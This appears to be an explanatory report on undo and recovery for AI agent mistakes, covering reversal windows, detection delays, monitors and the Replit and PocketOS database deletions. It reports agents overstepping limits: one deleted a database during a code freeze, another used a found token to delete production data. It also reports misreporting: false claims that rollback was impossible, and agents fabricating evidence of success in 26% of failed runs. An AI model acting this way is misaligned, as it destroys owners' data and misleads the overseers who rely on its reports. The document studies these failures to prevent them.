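| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Can someone reverse it? |
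|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | No |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | Usually, by returning to the previous version |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who ask for them | 4.4 | No, once someone has read them |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | Usually, unless there is an accident |

Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than exact measurements, but their order is plausible. A mistaken reminder wastes a minute, while a bad update to a live application can disrupt thousands of customers before anyone restores the old version.

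The medical records show another weakness in classifying actions by what they change. An agent that looks up a patient's diagnosis and shows it to the wrong person has disclosed it without changing any record, so there is no record to restore. Yet the lookup would seem to belong in the *Revisable by Design* class for actions that don't modify the outside world, which never need a rollback.

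## How long does a mistake stay reversible?

A mistake stays reversible until the software deletes the saved copy, somebody builds on the changed version, or the effect spreads beyond the user's control. The time until then is the *reversal window*. The *detection latency* is the time a person or monitor takes to detect the mistake. Undo protects the user only if the detection latency is shorter than the reversal window by enough time to make the repair.

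The consultant noticed that "old" had been deleted after about three and a half hours. A copy kept for 30 days would save her notes, but one that disappears when the agent's session ends might not.

### Seconds, sessions and months

The products described in earlier sections have very different windows:

| Action | Reversal window |
|---|---|
| Sending an email with Gmail's "Undo Send" | 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's setting |
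| Changing a database inside a transaction | Until the transaction commits |
| Editing a file with Kiro | Until the session ends |
| Editing a file with Claude Code's editing tools | About 30 days by default, for the 100 latest checkpoints in a session |
| Editing a file during an IBM Bob task | Until the user deletes the task |
| Removing a file from iCloud | 30 days |

Once a database transaction has committed, recovery depends on how long the database's owner keeps backups, which varies between services.

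Some of these windows end at a set time. Others end with an event, which is harder to predict. Claude Code makes a checkpoint at each prompt and keeps only the latest 100, so a user who sends 150 prompts in one session loses the first 50 checkpoints, even within the 30-day period. When the window starts also matters. A US credit cardholder's 60 days for disputing a charge begin with the first statement that shows it, when the customer has a chance to notice.

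The window for undoing a mistake can also be shorter than the user believes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system whose backups to an external disk failed for 60 days before Wu found the cause. During that time, its operator couldn't have relied on those backups to undo a mistake.

### How much of a window is enough?

Suppose the chance of noticing a mistake in the next minute is always the same, however long the mistake has already gone unnoticed. Detection times then follow an *exponential distribution*. If the mean detection time is *m* and the window is *W*, the share of mistakes that someone notices in time is

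**1 − exp(−W/m)**

The term exp(−W/m) is the share that nobody has noticed when the window closes.

If an agent sends an email with a 30-second delay and its user takes ten minutes on average to notice a mistake, W/m is 0.05 and the user catches 4.9% of mistakes in time. If a folder keeps deleted files for seven days and people take two days on average to notice that a file they need is gone, W/m is 3.5 and they catch 97.0% in time.

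The share of mistakes a user catches in time depends only on the ratio of the undo window to the mean detection time. If the two are equal, the user catches 63% of mistakes. Catching 90% takes a window 2.3 times as long as the mean, which is 23 minutes for the email user. With a 30-second delay, she would have to notice mistakes within 13 seconds on average to catch 90%.

If everyone who notices a mistake reverses it, the share caught in time is *s* in the invented example from earlier sections, where 1% of actions are wrong, each uncorrected error does $500 of harm and each reversal costs $10. Undo costs $4.76 per action with a 30-second delay, in which users catch 4.9% of errors, and $0.25 with a seven-day window, in which they catch 97.0%. Asking first costs $4.00 per action if people catch 30% of errors in the dialog. The delay would have to last a little over two minutes for undo to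 cost the same.

### Why real detection times may not fit

In the model, all mistakes are equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that half the mistakes are slips that people notice after ten seconds on average, and the other half are errors that take nearly 20 minutes to notice. The overall mean is still ten minutes, but a 30-second delay catches about 49% of the mistakes instead of 4.9%. This may be why "Undo Send" works better for people who write their own emails than it would for an agent's user.

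Some mistakes are never noticed. If 8% stay hidden, as in Zhong's collection of file incidents, the seven-day window covers about 89% of mistakes instead of 97%, and even an unlimited window can't cover more than 92%.

People also often notice mistakes when something prompts them to look. If the consultant uses her interview notes every Friday and the agent deletes them on a Monday, she finds out four days later, when she can still recover them with a five-day undo window but not with a three-day one. The exponential formula would predict a gradual improvement between the two.

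### What measurements exist

Researchers have mostly measured detection latency in agent steps, not hours. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude drafted notes on each run, and two people checked the notes and decided on the final labels. The labels marked the error that led to the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

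Half the runs contained the decisive error by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12, and showed a visible sign by about step 16. The median gap between the error and the point where the agent could no longer recover on its own was one step, although 239 runs had a gap of more than ten.

In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The first sign came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

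"Past recovery" here means only that the agent didn't recover. A person with a checkpoint could still have returned to step 1, but would have lost more than 20 steps of work. Finding a mistake late can therefore mean losing a lot of work, even when the mistake can still be reversed.

Other studies found similar delays. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that when agents operated ordinary programs through the screen, errors became evident a median of 17 steps after their root cause, mostly at the end of the run. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven runs. These studies measure when an error becomes visible in the record, and a user who is doing something else may notice it much later.

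Wu's study is one of the few to measure the delay in hours and days. He built and operates a system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends him the results. Over eight weeks, he documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file that the software treated as a control file, after which every reply to the user arrived empty.

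These delays are longer than typical because Wu included only failures that had escaped the automatic indicators. On the other hand, the data omit failures that nobody has found yet. They also come from one system with one operator. Still, a 60-day delay would outlast every fixed-length window in the table above.

In another reported case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia on 18 June 2026. The company learned of it in August, at least 44 days later, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the files were opened.

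In some cases there is no time to reverse a mistake. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how NewsBreak's AI published an invented story about a murder on Christmas Day. Nobody had a chance to stop it before publication, and the local police had to deny it publicly.

### How later work closes the window early

Restoring a saved copy can erase later work, as with the colleague's corrections to the consultant's spreadsheet. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in November 2026 with four versions of a small text file. An agent's edit came first, then in some cases another person's, and then one of three recovery methods:

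- restoring the whole saved file,
- restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, or
- a *three-way merge*, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's edit from later ones.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole file | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
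| Someone edited a different paragraph | Later edit lost | Later edit kept, nothing restored | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later edit lost | Later edit kept, nothing restored | Later edit kept, nothing restored |

All four files gave the same result in every cell. Restoring the whole file erased later work in all eight cases where there was any. In 12 of the 48 observations, the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, and it did not apply the agent's edit.

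When the edits overlapped, a person made the decision. This is sensible, because if the agent changed a price from $500 to $600 and a colleague then changed it to $650, software can't determine whether the colleague would still want $650 without the agent's change.

The same problem appeared in Git, where the tested undo command removes the latest version from the branch's history. When a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's version and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on the disk. In another test, an undo during an unfinished merge restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

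An agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also erased the row. A check that only compared the database with the original would have reported a perfect recovery.

Changes to existing rows took effect before the database tool returned its answer, so a later rollback command could not undo them. Waghmare and Sufi could still restore the old value if they had recorded it. Their reversal went ahead only if nobody had changed the row since, and it did not affect changes to other rows.

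They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. After a restart, the text was lost in Chromium and Firefox too, and they didn't test this in Safari. Editors with formatting came back empty in all three browsers. If the page saved every change to the browser's local storage, the text survived a closed tab in all three. How long the text in a closed tab can be recovered therefore depends partly on the page's design, which an agent may have no way of knowing.

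These are small tests on invented data. Each situation used two or four pieces of text, and nobody edited anything while a recovery was running. Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show that such losses can happen but not how often they do. The difference between browsers could also come from the test method, because the researchers operated Safari differently.

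The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much later work could matter. Suppose people notice a mistake after two days on average, the copy lasts seven days, and the first later edit to the file comes after four days on average, also at random. People notice 97.0% of the mistakes while the copy exists, but they notice only about 66% before anyone else has edited the file. For the remaining 31%, restoring the whole file would erase somebody's work.

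### Rewinding and then replaying later work

Software can remove a mistake and then redo the work that came after it, so users don't have to choose between keeping the mistake and losing the later work. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built this for an email server, using three steps they call rewind, repair and replay.

Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter on Monday that discards legitimate mail, and notices on Tuesday. With an ordinary backup, she would restore Monday's mailboxes and lose everything that arrived afterwards. With Brown and Patterson's system, she does the following:

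1. She rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a point before the mistake.
2. She repairs the filter.
3. The system replays Monday's and Tuesday's mail deliveries and user commands on the repaired server.

The replay works because a proxy in front of the server records people's requests, such as "delete this message", rather than what the faulty server did with them. The filter can therefore process each message again and handle it correctly.

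Replay can confuse people who have already seen the old results. For example, a message that somebody read on Monday might disappear because the repaired filter now removes it, so the system puts an explanation in that person's mailbox. If a user's later command could destroy something and may have depended on the old results, the system can cancel the command and let the user decide again.

Brown and Patterson also gave administrators more time to undo failed email deliveries. When the server can't deliver a message, it normally sends the sender a final failure notice. Their system first sends a notice that it will keep trying, and typically delays the final one for four hours. If the administrator fixes the server in that time, the message still arrives. Once the final notice has gone out, the system won't deliver the message on replay, because the sender may already have acted on the notice.

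They tested it with 10,000 simulated users at peak load. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround that kept the rewind itself reversible. The storage system's own restore function took eight seconds but couldn't be undone. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so a full day at peak load would take roughly 18 hours to replay. Noticing a mistake late therefore makes the repair slower as well as riskier. Storage was less of a problem, since a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of records.

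The paper didn't test whether real administrators recovered better with the system. The system also relies on requests passing through a standard interface that the proxy understands.

### Redoing only what the mistake affected

Replaying everything is wasteful if the mistake affected only a few files. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system for repairing a computer after a break-in. Retro records which programs read and changed which files. Once the administrator identifies the attacker's first action, Retro restores the files that action changed and reruns only the later actions whose inputs are now different.

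In the paper's example, an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the password file. Alice later logs in, and her login reads that file. Retro doesn't have to repeat Alice's login, because Eve didn't change Alice's entry. If Alice then changes her password, the new password survives the repair.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks. It repaired six without help. In two others, the administrator had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two the administrator had to redo some work by hand. Retro also had to stop for input when a program had contacted another computer, since it couldn't safely repeat the connection. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that extends the idea to several machines.

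Retro's recording slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. Retro deletes old logs when it runs out of space, so the size of the disk limits how far back a mistake can be reversed. Kim and colleagues estimate that a 2 TB disk would cover a year for a website that produces 4 GB a day. At 150 GB a day, the same disk would last 13 days.

An agent's mistake, like a break-in, can affect many later actions. Retro might suit a shared server where an agent works beside people, but the 2010 tests didn't include agents. Its repair also starts only after somebody has identified the bad action. An attacker who knows about Retro could avoid notice until Retro has deleted the relevant logs.

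### Noticing sooner

The easiest improvement may be for the harness to show a short list of what changed as soon as the agent finishes. If the 2:05 message had listed the deletion of "old", the consultant could have noticed three hours earlier, before her colleague corrected the spreadsheet at 4:00. Wu's experience also supports looking at results. People caught about 70% of his hidden failures when they read the system's output and found it odd. He now spends 30 minutes a week using the system purely as a user would.

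Automatic checks can run more often than human checks, but they miss a lot. Zhao and colleagues had a second model read each run up to a certain point and judge whether the run was already past recovery. The monitor found only 18.2% of the cases that were past recovery when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before the point of no recovery. A monitor will therefore probably do better if the harness gives it the user's request as well as the agent's actions.

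Software can also make errors more obvious. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error message from a tool as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. A tidying tool could, for example, stop with an error if it deletes more files than the user expected.

Alerting the agent to a mistake may not be enough. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents on software tasks recovered from 76% of their first mistakes, whether or not they noticed them. When operating a computer through the screen, agents recovered from 18% of the mistakes they noticed and 16% of those they didn't. The agents that Zhong and colleagues tested with YoloFS usually recovered, but they had a snapshot to return to. An alert is more useful if it goes to a person or comes with a way to roll back.

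Alerts can fail along with the system they watch. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's system, a filter meant to limit messages at night blocked the emergency messages, another program recorded a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking. Wu now sends emergency messages by a separate route. He also breaks things deliberately to test each alarm, and found this way that 67 of his checks had been running no code for months.

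Finally, someone investigating a mistake needs a log that the agent can't edit. The attacker in Kim's example deletes the last hour of the system log to hide her break-in. An agent can mislead its user without being malicious. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success and made up evidence for it, usually after it could no longer recover. The harness's record of tool calls can expose such a claim, but only if the agent can't edit it.

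Logs should last at least as long as backups. If a company keeps backups for 30 days but logs for only seven, someone who notices a problem on day 20 still has the right version but may not be able to tell which one it is.

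## Did recovery work when agents destroyed data?

Recovery worked in the two best-documented cases, at Replit in July 2025 and at PocketOS in April 2026. Both owners at first had reason to think the data was gone, but recovered it from copies they hadn't known they could use. In October 2026, a Swedish television production lost a finished season because its backup had failed, but it isn't clear that an agent deleted it. The only source for a fourth widely reported case, in which a developer lost 48,000 files, is a single Reddit post.

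### Replit: a rollback that the agent called impossible

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app on Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. According to SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capital letters.

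The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent could reach them because Replit then used one database for both testing and live data. Lemkin learned of the loss when the agent told him the database appeared to be empty.

The agent also told Lemkin that rollback didn't work for databases and that it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that on 19 July, a day after announcing the deletion, he wrote that the rollback had worked. A Replit spokesperson also told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the mistake and that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim that restoring was impossible. This account is probably right, since Replit and an angry customer agree on it, although neither seems to have published a count of the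 restored records.

SaaStr calls the agent's false claim about rollback an attempt at concealment. But it also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollback, so the agent may just have made up an answer.

The agent's explanations of the deletion are no more reliable. 80 Level quotes two. In the first, the agent said something had cleared the data since Lemkin last logged in. In the second, it said it had run a command that changes the database's structure because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. If that were literally true, the data would already have been missing when the agent ran the command.

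### PocketOS: backups that seemed to be gone

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about an incident on 24 April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system for testing. A credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway the delete request. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

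The backups Crane could see disappeared too, except for one from three months earlier. He contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

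He published his post at that point, and reports based on it describe a lasting loss. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, says the data from the intervening months was permanently lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, records "significant data loss".

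Later statements contradict the earlier accounts. On Sunday, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that "the customer is back up with all their data". In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Cooper both say the repair took 30 minutes from when Cooper got involved. Crane doesn't seem to have said explicitly that every record came back, but he hasn't disputed Railway's statement.

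Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who never set up backups. He also writes that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable", so those may have survived too. Crane had understood from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway hasn't made clear which copy it used for the recovery.

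The best-known part of Crane's post is what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This may be accurate, but a language model writes an explanation like this from the conversation so far, which by then included an upset customer and a deleted database. It would probably have written a similar confession whatever had led to the deletion. Railway's account establishes, without relying on the confession, that the agent found the token and made the call.

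### Two cases with weaker evidence

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that Mastiff, which produces the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted the finished season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown", according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

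TV4's programme director then said that no independently acting agent was involved and that the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. Later that day, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports this sequence and adds that Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* points out, so outsiders can't check either version.

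Nobody disputes that the edit is gone. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to start again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Aftonbladet puts the loss at several hundred days of work.

The evidence is even weaker for a claim posted on Reddit in September 2026. A developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds, and the post later disappeared. News sites repeated the claim, but nobody seems to have confirmed it, so the comparison below leaves it out.

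The developer's explanation is at least plausible. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he had asked the agent to work only on copies. The old test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. When the agent cleaned up the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted the originals. It also destroyed the project's Git history, so Git could not restore the files, though it could still list thousands of their names. The agent reported the damage itself. The developer admitted that he had no proper copy elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*.

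### The three cases compared

| | Replit | PocketOS | *The Challenge Sverige* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Change nothing without permission | A routine task in the staging environment | Unknown, if there was an agent |
| What disappeared | The live database | The live database and the visible backups | The finished edit of a season |
| What survived | Replit's checkpoints | A three-month-old backup and at least one newer copy at Railway | The raw footage |
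| How the owner found out | The agent said the database appeared empty | Not described, but Crane knew within ten minutes | Not reported |
| What came back | The database, within about a day | The database, after about two days | None of the edit |
| Who says so | Lemkin and Replit | Crane and Railway | TV4 for the loss, anonymous sources for the agent's role |

Recovery worked in two of the three cases, but that doesn't show how often it works in general, because newspapers report spectacular losses, while a developer who restores a folder in two minutes has no reason to tell anyone.

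Publicity may also have helped the recoveries. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday, and Railway's chief executive handled his case personally. A less well-known Railway customer complained in the forum thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* that after weeks of waiting the data was "effectively lost", because the backups contained a database that was already empty. This account is unverified and concerns a different fault, but such failures rarely reach the news.

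### Why some copies survived

One common explanation for failed recovery is that people keep their backups in the same place as the data. Crane blames this for the loss of his recent backups, and it would also fit the case of the developer whose Git history was in the folder the agent damaged. It can't be tested in the Swedish case, because nobody has published why the backup failed.

Storing copies of data far apart isn't enough to protect it. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund worth $124 billion, with no AI agent involved. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund had copies in more than one region, but the deletion reached those too. The fund recovered its data from a backup with another company.

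This points to a second explanation, that one credential could delete both the data and the copies. The token that the agent found at PocketOS had access to everything in the account. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, and says that Railway neither warned of its other powers nor offered narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The token evidently couldn't destroy every copy that Railway held, though.

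An *independent backup* is one that neither the agent nor anyone using its credentials can delete. Keeping it with a different provider also protects against the main provider's mistakes and disputes. In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS incident, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. Customers whose only backups are at Railway might not be able to reach them during such an outage.

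An independent backup also has to work. The software company GitLab lost its production database in January 2017, when an engineer cleared a data directory while repairing a copy of the database. He noticed within a second or two, but too late to prevent the loss. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, recounts that several of GitLab's backup systems then turned out to be unusable. The company recovered using a snapshot that someone had made for the staging environment six hours earlier. The Swedish production may also have had a backup that nobody had tried to restore.

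The third explanation, that users don't know what they can restore, accounts for much of the delay at Replit and PocketOS, though not for the deletions. Lemkin had a working rollback, but the agent told him he didn't. Crane didn't know about the disaster backups, and for more than 30 hours nobody at Railway told him they could help. If the repair took 30 minutes, nearly all of the two-day wait was spent finding someone who knew it was possible.

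Much of the reconstruction on Saturday would have been unnecessary if Crane had known that the full database was coming back. His customers worked from the three-month-old version during the wait, so PocketOS may have had to combine their new entries with the recovered data. A company could avoid some of these problems by restoring a backup to a test system before giving an agent access to anything important. It would learn whether the backup works, how long a restore takes and whom to call.

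### Would a confirmation have helped?

At Replit, a confirmation prompt would probably have helped, because Lemkin had forbidden all changes and had reason to refuse any request. But he had already said no many times, and asking again would have been a poor substitute for a freeze that the software enforced. Replit could have enforced one, since it ran both the agent and the database.

The confirmation prompt could still have failed. According to the agent, another program had reported "No changes detected" before the command ran. A non-programmer who had spent more than 100 hours on the project might well have approved a command that looked harmless.

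PocketOS is a harder case because several programs could have asked for confirmation. Crane says the agent's rules prohibited it from running destructive commands unless the user requested them, so it should have asked him first. It didn't, and he concludes that written instructions to a model can't be the only protection. Cursor could have shown him the command before running it, but the command contained a volume ID and nothing to indicate that the volume held live data. He might have assumed that the volume belonged to staging, as the agent said it had.

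Railway was better placed to ask for confirmation. It could look up which service was using the volume, and its request would have applied to any program that used the token. Crane proposes requiring the customer to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't be enough if the request went back to the agent, which could supply the name, so the request would have to reach a person through a channel the agent couldn't use.

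However, Abdelwahab points out that companies also delete volumes with automatic scripts, which rely on the deletion running when they request it. A mandatory text message would interrupt all of them. Railway chose to delay deletions instead, which lets scripts continue and gives the owner time to reverse a bad one. This would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane knew about the deletion within minutes. His software would still have gone offline, but perhaps for less than an hour.

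Nobody outside the companies knows what command ran in the case of *The Challenge Sverige* or who gave it. If the Reddit developer's story is true, a confirmation prompt would have helped him little, because it would have described clearing out an old test folder, which he wanted the agent to do.

### What the companies changed

Replit began separating test databases from live ones within days of Lemkin's posts. It also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, and gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode was a real code freeze.

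Replit's current documentation describes a different kind of recovery from the one that restored Lemkin's data. A checkpoint now restores the code and the test database, but never the live database. For live data, Replit keeps a continuous history for seven days by default, and the owner can restore the database to any second in that period. Customers can shorten the period to six hours or turn the history off, and those on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days. They can also schedule daily backups.

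Restoring live data from the continuous history has a risk: the owner can afterwards go further back but not forward again. If the agent deletes a table at 3:00 pm and the owner mistakenly restores the database to 3:00 am, twelve hours of good data are lost, and this method can't bring them back. Replit advises users to check the time carefully before they confirm.

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its API, as it already did for deletions on its website. It also delays deleting backups and has promised to make each token's scope clearer. When Tom's Hardware covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), its reporter had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

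Forty-eight hours is short for a mistake that nobody notices at once. The agent deleted PocketOS's volume on a Friday afternoon, so the period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A rental company would notice on Saturday that its software had failed, but an office that closes for the weekend might not find out until Monday, after the period had ended.

The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. In the forum thread *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had accidentally replaced a volume's contents was told that the grace period applies to deleted volumes, not wiped ones. A reply in another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, similarly distinguishes deleting the volume, as PocketOS's agent did, from deleting tables inside a running database. An agent with the database's password could delete tables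 as easily as it could delete a volume.

For those cases, Railway's customers still need backups, which they have to make by hand or schedule themselves. Railway's *Backups* explained this before the incident. If a deletion is equally likely at any time of day, the latest daily backup will be 12 hours old on average. PocketOS spent most of a weekend working from a backup that was three months old.

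## Does available undo make users and agents less careful?

Undo probably makes people somewhat less careful, which is partly its purpose. This would be a problem if the added carelessness cancelled out the protection, but experiments that test this directly are hard to find. The best evidence comes from car safety, where drivers seem to have offset only part of the benefit by taking more risks. Research on AI agents has found that a few words can make a model far less cautious, but the words tested were about permission, not undo.

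### What safer cars did to drivers

*Risk compensation* is the tendency to act less carefully when protection against harm is available. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975. In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that 20% more people would die on the roads each year without these devices, but Peltzman examined the trend in actual deaths and concluded that the rules hadn't reduced them. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer drove faster. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) made the more modest claim that drivers seemed to have taken more risks since the rules came in.

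In 1982, Gerald Wilde, a professor at Queen's University in Canada, went further with his theory of *risk homeostasis*. In this theory, people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. A safety device would then change how people drive but not how often they get hurt, unless it also changed how much risk they accept. Wilde pointed to taxis in Munich, where those with anti-lock brakes and those without crashed about equally often over three years.

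Most later evidence is against full offsetting. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed Peltzman's analysis. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles and associated the federal standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths. It also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the safety devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

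A study of Newfoundland's seat belt law found no sign that wearing belts made drivers less careful, and the result is especially clear because the study had a comparison group. When Newfoundland began to enforce the law, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 16% to 77%, while it barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Researchers observed drivers' speed, following distance and behaviour at amber lights and left turns. The changes were similar in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways.

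Risk compensation does occur in many fields, but it generally cancels less than half of the direct benefit.

### What this predicts for undo

If undo works like a seat belt, people who have it will let an agent do more and will check less before each action, but they will suffer less lasting damage overall. Designers wanted some of this change in behavior, because a consultant who hesitates over every harmless edit wastes time.

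A checkpoint protects files on the consultant's laptop but not the client who receives the wrong attachment, just as a seat belt protects the driver but not pedestrians. This is the more worrying part of the analogy, because if the checkpoint makes her less careful about everything the agent does, the extra harm will come from the actions it doesn't cover.

Users may also misjudge what undo covers. Few know that a checkpoint may miss deletions made through the shell, and someone who has successfully rewound several bad edits has good reason to expect the next rewind to work too. Users might therefore be least careful with the actions they can't undo.

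The cost comparison from earlier sections gives an idea of how much carelessness undo can tolerate. In the invented example, where users reversed 90% of wrong actions, asking first cost $4.00 per action and each wrong action cost $59 on average with undo. Undo therefore loses its advantage when the error rate, *p*, reaches

**p = $4.00 ÷ $59 ≈ 6.8%**

The original rate was 1%, so undo would have to lead to nearly seven times as many mistakes. With the figures for agents, a much smaller increase is enough. If a confirmation catches 13.6% of errors and users reverse only 39% afterwards, the rate has to rise only from 1% to about 1.6%.

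People might also check less afterwards. In the first version of the example, if undo doubled the error rate to 2%, users would have to reverse at least 61% of the mistakes for undo to remain better than asking.

### How little researchers have measured

In a 2002 study by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, photography students chose one of two prints to keep. Students who could still swap their print afterwards ended up liking it less than students whose choice was final. The study didn't measure how carefully they chose, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether undo makes people less careful.

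Experiments on whether backups or version control make people careless are also hard to find, though one wouldn't be very difficult to run. Researchers could give two groups the same agent and tasks, telling one group that it can restore everything and the other that all changes are permanent. They would measure how often people looked at a change before accepting it and how much damage was left at the end. They could add a third group, with an undo command that covered files but not email, to test whether people notice the gap.

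### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

The closest thing to field data comes from the study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

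One interpretation is that users became complacent and stopped looking because nothing terrible happened in their first few hundred sessions. Four more interruptions in every hundred turns are a small substitute for reading each request. The Decoder summarised the finding as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

Anthropic interprets this as a sensible change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it work and step in when it goes wrong. The paid testers refused so few dangerous commands that users who give up permission prompts may lose little protection. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled while their average number of interventions per session fell from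 5.4 to 3.3, although the models and the product may have improved in the meantime.

The sensible-method reading seems slightly more likely to me, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more. But we can't tell from the data, because Anthropic counted interruptions, not the mistakes that users failed to stop. Someone who interrupts nine turns in a hundred could be catching nearly every serious error or only a few.

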